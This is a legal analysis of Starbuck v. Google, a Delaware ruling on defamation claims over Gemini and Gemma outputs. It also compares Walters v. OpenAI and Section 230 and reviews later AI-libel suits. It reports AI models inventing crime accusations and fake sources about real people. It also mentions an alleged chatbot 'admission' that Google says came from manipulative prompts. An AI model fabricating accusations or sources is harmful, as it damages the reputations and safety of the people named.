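Adams agreed with Starbuck, who alleges that his children and colleagues received the outputs and that two strangers approached him about false claims from Google's AI. In her view, a plaintiff who alleges mass publication can't be expected to describe how each of thousands of people came to read a statement. She noted that courts presume somebody read a newspaper if it has a circulation.

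She also relied on Gemini's supposed statement that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about Starbuck. She called it "the necessary link" between the 22 outputs and people who might have read them. If the figure is right, many people other than Starbuck read something false about him. The 22 outputs could have gone to Starbuck alone or to some of those users, and at this stage she had to choose the inference that helped him.

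Adams listed three things that would have to be true for the figure to count: Google's AI tracks the users to whom it gives information, it counted the false statements correctly, and Starbuck did not manipulate it into producing the number. Suppose, very generously, that each has an even chance of being true and that none affects the others. The chance that all three are true is then

$$0.5\times 0.5\times 0.5=0.125$$

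An allegation with a one-in-eight chance of being true is conceivable, but a federal judge might well decide it isn't plausible. The real chance is probably much lower, since Gemini had no apparent way to count how many people read its answers.

Adams also treated Google's objection as broader than it needed to be. She wrote that the company was asking her to infer that the AI "never told the truth". Google needed to argue only that the AI was known to invent facts, so its unconfirmed claims were weak evidence even if some of them were true.

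Comparing the outputs to a newspaper has a more basic problem. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same article, but a chatbot writes a new answer in each conversation. Even if 2.8 million people did receive falsehoods about Starbuck, they may have received quite different ones, and none of them may have seen the 22 outputs he is suing over. The only known recipient of each output is whoever typed the prompt. If Starbuck typed it, there was no publication in that conversation. If somebody working for him typed it, Google can argue that he invited the statement, which in many states would defeat the claim.

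Adams probably reached the right result on publication anyway. Starbuck alleges directly that the 22 outputs reached his children and colleagues, and Delaware judges must credit even vague allegations if they tell the defendant what the claim is. Adams acknowledged that this may be difficult to prove.

### Actual malice

Starbuck argued that Google knew about the problem because he had complained on X in 2023 and 2024 and his lawyers had written to the company twice in the summer of 2025. He also cited Gemini output that he presented as an "admission" of deliberate bias. Google answered that his X posts were about Bard, that his legal complaint did not describe the letters' contents, and that manipulative prompts had produced the "admission".

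The letters are Starbuck's best evidence. Adams thought they might have identified "the same 22 representations" and reached the people who police the models' outputs, who could have made a correction but did not. Google objected that the letters had gone to its legal department, not its engineers. Adams replied that creating and managing such tools is "certainly a team effort", and that the lawyers might be among the people responsible. She also saw no rule requiring Starbuck to explain how Google could have fixed the models.

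The letters probably couldn't have identified all 22 statements, since they were sent before the statements appeared and the stories kept changing. They could have warned Google about the invented shooting in a Nashville car park only if a model had already generated that story two months before the output in Starbuck's list. More likely, they described several similar accusations. Starbuck would then have to persuade the court that someone who knows a model keeps generating false claims that a man committed crimes, and leaves it running unchanged, is reckless about the next false claim. Jurors would probably find that argument reasonable, but Adams didn't have to decide whether it is legally sufficient.

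Adams gave the posts on X less weight but did not discard them, because Google had merged Bard into Gemini. She treated the "admission" as an allegation that supports actual malice. She reasoned that an AI tool might be able to "review and understand its own programming and design", know that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck, and report this accurately. She acknowledged that this theory might be "sensational" but left it for discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also uses the word "sensational" for this way of proving malice.

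This theory is defensible as a reading of Delaware's rules, though very doubtful as a description of language models. It should also matter less once Starbuck's lawyers have seen Google's internal documents. If those show no plan to defame conservatives, it is hard to imagine a court accepting the chatbot's account as clear and convincing proof.

Adams added that the models allegedly fabricated their sources, a point the parties had not explicitly argued. Courts have treated invented sources as a sign of actual malice. That makes sense for a reporter, who knows when he has made up an interview. But a model's made-up link to Rolling Stone reveals little about what anyone at Google knew, unless someone had already told the company this was happening.

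### Damages

Google argued that Tennessee law applies because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not recognise defamation per se. It cited *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), in which the state's Supreme Court held that courts may not presume damages. It also argued that Starbuck had not identified any specific harm to his reputation and had alleged too little about his distress.

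Starbuck cited a later decision of the same court, *West v. Media General Convergence* (2001), which allows a plaintiff to rely on humiliation or emotional distress without proving a financial loss. Adams found that Starbuck had alleged distress in enough detail. Starbuck says he fears that someone will attack him or his family over the invented crimes, and that this fear grew after the assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk. He also alleges that the FBI is investigating death threats against him. The claim survived under Tennessee law, and Google did not argue that it failed under Delaware law, so Adams did not need to choose between them.

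The choice may matter a great deal later because under Tennessee law Starbuck would have to prove an actual injury. He is asking for more than $15 million. He was already a controversial activist, so Google will presumably question how much of his fear came from the outputs rather than from everything else people say about him.

### Walters v. OpenAI and the value of a warning

Google relied repeatedly on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*, the case began when a journalist asked ChatGPT about a matter involving gun rights, and its answer falsely named Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, as someone accused of embezzlement. The journalist distrusted the answer and soon established that it was wrong.

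The Georgia court decided the case on summary judgment. At that stage the parties have exchanged evidence, and the judge asks whether there is anything left for a jury to decide. That difference accounts for most of the contrast with Starbuck's case:

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Starbuck v. Google* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stage | After discovery | Before discovery |
| Warnings | OpenAI proved what they were and that users saw them | Google asserts that they exist, but their wording and placement are not in evidence |
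| The reader | A journalist who did not believe the answer | Mostly unidentified, though two people asked Starbuck whether the claims were true |
| What the company knew | Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false | Starbuck alleges two letters before the outputs |
| Argument for malice | OpenAI marketed a tool it knew could hallucinate | Google engineered its AI to defame him and ignored his warnings |

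Google presented *Walters* as requiring courts to consider both whether a reasonable reader could have been misled and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams rejected the requirement of actual belief, because under Delaware law the only question is whether the recipient would understand the statement as defamatory. This puts Starbuck in a better position than Walters, since a member of the mothers' group who doubted the story about assault allegations could still count as a recipient.

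Google argued that no reasonable person would rely on an answer that came with one of its warnings, and that a company that warns its users is not acting with malice. Adams declined to consider either argument until she knows what the warnings said, how prominent they were and who saw them. She also refused to take judicial notice of the warnings, which would have meant accepting their contents without evidence.

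Those details could decide the first argument, and they may differ between the Gemini app and AI Studio. They matter less for the second. A warning is fairly good evidence against malice even if nobody reads it, since a company that tells people its model makes mistakes is probably not trying to make them believe everything the model says.

Google has made the same argument about AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not take the summaries as statements of fact, because of the disclaimers. If disclaimers always had that effect, an AI company could avoid liability for any accusation by attaching one sentence to it. But a newspaper can't avoid liability for a false murder accusation by printing "this may be wrong" above it. Google's marketing also weakens its argument,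 because people are unlikely to use a search engine whose answers they aren't supposed to believe.

A German court rejected a similar argument. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* reports that Google told the Regional Court of Munich that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court still ordered Google to stop spreading false claims that connected two publishers with scams. UTS (2026) notes that the ruling is preliminary, and American courts don't have to follow it. German law also lacks the American requirement of actual malice.

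### Can a model's output be defamatory at all?

Adams did not decide whether Google can be held liable for its models' outputs, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output "can be defamatory". She wrote that she was taking no position on whether Starbuck's claims are viable in these "murky waters". She also did not decide whether any of the 22 outputs is true, though Google doesn't contend that any of them is.

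Google could still argue that a model's output isn't a statement of fact by anyone, because the model assembles probable words without any belief about Starbuck, and the engineers who built it never thought about him. Google has already made a similar argument in Illinois about the text of an AI Overview, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*.

In defamation law, the meaning of a statement depends mainly on how a reasonable reader would understand it. "She accused him of rape after a concert in Nashville", with three articles cited in support, reads like a factual claim whether a person or a program wrote it. Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, told Bensinger that Frankenstein can't build a monster that goes around killing people and then claim to have had nothing to do with it. The comparison is partly unfair to Google, which did not set out to build something harmful. The lack of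 a human author is a better argument that Google was not at fault than that the words are not defamatory.

### Section 230

Many people assume that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects Google from suits like this. The 1996 law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a stranger uploads a YouTube video that falsely accuses Starbuck of rape, Starbuck can sue the stranger but generally not Google.

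Google did not include Section 230 among the three grounds of its motion. It could probably still raise the defence, but doing so would be difficult because the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. According to Starbuck, the question that led to the story about Brittany McPhail contained none of the story's details. No other website seems to have supplied them either, so it is hard to identify another provider of the information.

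A company can argue that its model is a neutral tool that responds to whatever users type. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites *Goddard v. Google* (2009), in which a federal court protected Google even though its software had suggested keywords to advertisers accused of fraud. The argument is most convincing when the user supplies the lie, for example by asking a model to turn a false accusation into a press release, and weakest when the user asks an honest question and the model adds a false accusation.

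Volokh and Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect content that an AI generates. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that generated text might fall outside Section 230, but the Court decided the case without interpreting the law. *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses a ruling on tools that write advertisements. If a company can lose its protection for advertisements that an advertiser helped create, it is in a worse position when its model invents the whole story.

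Google's liability is less clear for AI Overviews because they draw on other people's pages. Google would have a better defence if an overview repeated a newspaper's mistake than if it invented one. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) points out that plaintiffs usually complain of accusations that appear only in the AI's answer.

### Who publishes when someone else runs Gemma?

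When Gemma answers in AI Studio, Google's computers generate the text and send it to the reader, so Google is the obvious publisher. The same is true of the API, although a developer who passes the answer on may also be a publisher. It is much harder to say whether Google is the publisher when someone else runs a downloaded copy, and no US court seems to have decided that question.

In the earlier example of a background-check service built on Gemma, the company selling the service would be easier to hold liable than Google. The company chose the model, generated the report and sent it to the landlord, while Google supplied the model file months earlier and may not know the service exists.

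If a private user runs Gemma on a laptop, nobody sends the accusation anywhere. Google could compare itself to a typewriter maker, who isn't responsible for what people type, although a typewriter doesn't supply the words. A plaintiff would prefer to compare Gemma to an encyclopaedia on a disc, whose publisher can be liable for a false entry even though the customer opens it at home. The accusation was in some sense already in Gemma's file, because a model with its randomness turned off will normally give the same answer to the same prompt. But nobody can check every answer Gemma might give before it is released, as editors can check every entry in an encyclopaedia.

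Proving actual malice would be even harder. If Google published the accusation when it released the parameters of Gemma 3 in March 2025, the letters from Starbuck's lawyers came too late to show what Google knew then. If publication happens whenever a copy generates the text, the letters may have come before publication, but Google could not correct copies on other people's computers. Adams's theory depends on people having failed to act "even while they could do so". Google could have stopped offering new downloads, so a court might treat copies downloaded after a warning differently from earlier ones.

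A private person wouldn't usually need to prove actual malice and could argue that Google was negligent. Google could point out that its model card warned developers that Gemma might make false statements, but a plaintiff could use the same warning to show that Google knew this while recommending Gemma for answering questions. The licence makes users responsible for outputs, but it can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it.

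This could matter to Starbuck, who attributes at least 14 of the 22 outputs to Gemma without identifying where anyone ran it. Adams refers to all the products as "Google AI", so her ruling doesn't address the point. If the outputs came from AI Studio, as Google's complaint about "developer tools" suggests, he avoids the problem. For the same reason, removing Gemma from AI Studio may have reduced Google's legal risk more than it reduced the number of false accusations.

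### The cases since July

No appeal, settlement or evidence from discovery in Starbuck's case seems to be public as of mid-October 2026. An appeal at this stage would have been difficult because Delaware's Supreme Court rarely reviews unfinished cases. In August, the court refused Fox News such a review in a $787 million defamation suit by California's governor, Gavin Newsom (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Del. High Court Won't Toss Newsom Defamation Suit*).

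Other plaintiffs' claims avoid some of Starbuck's difficulties. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google after customers began cancelling contracts. Bensinger reports that the customers had read in Google's search results that the company had settled with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the state had never sued it. Wolf River can point to customers who believed the claim and took their business elsewhere. A court is also less likely to treat a local contractor as a public figure, so Wolf River may not have to prove actual malice.

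That makes the case a better test of whether Google is liable for ordinary errors, but it has moved slowly. Google tried to move it to federal court but missed a deadline, so the judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. It still seems to be pending there.

In Utah, a man named Murray alleges that an AI Overview invented sex-crime accusations against him. He says he lost clients, strangers confronted him in shops, and his house cleaners stopped coming after their mother read the claims. His case, *Murray v. Alphabet*, moved to federal court in May 2026. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* lists the two suits it covers as the eighth and ninth such cases in US courts, so judges still have few decisions to follow.

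*Keene v. Google* is the most useful comparison with Starbuck's case because a federal judge in Illinois has applied the stricter standard to it. James Keene served 17 months in prison for a cannabis offence and later inspired the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and he is seeking at least $250 million. World Journal reports that on 14 September 2026 the court accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others and let Keene file a new complaint.

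Keene amended his suit on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The new version alleges that Google kept publishing false statements about him until at least late September, long after he had told the company they were wrong. The additions seem intended to show what Google knew. If the court finds them plausible, other plaintiffs will have a way to argue actual malice without relying on what a chatbot wrote about its maker.
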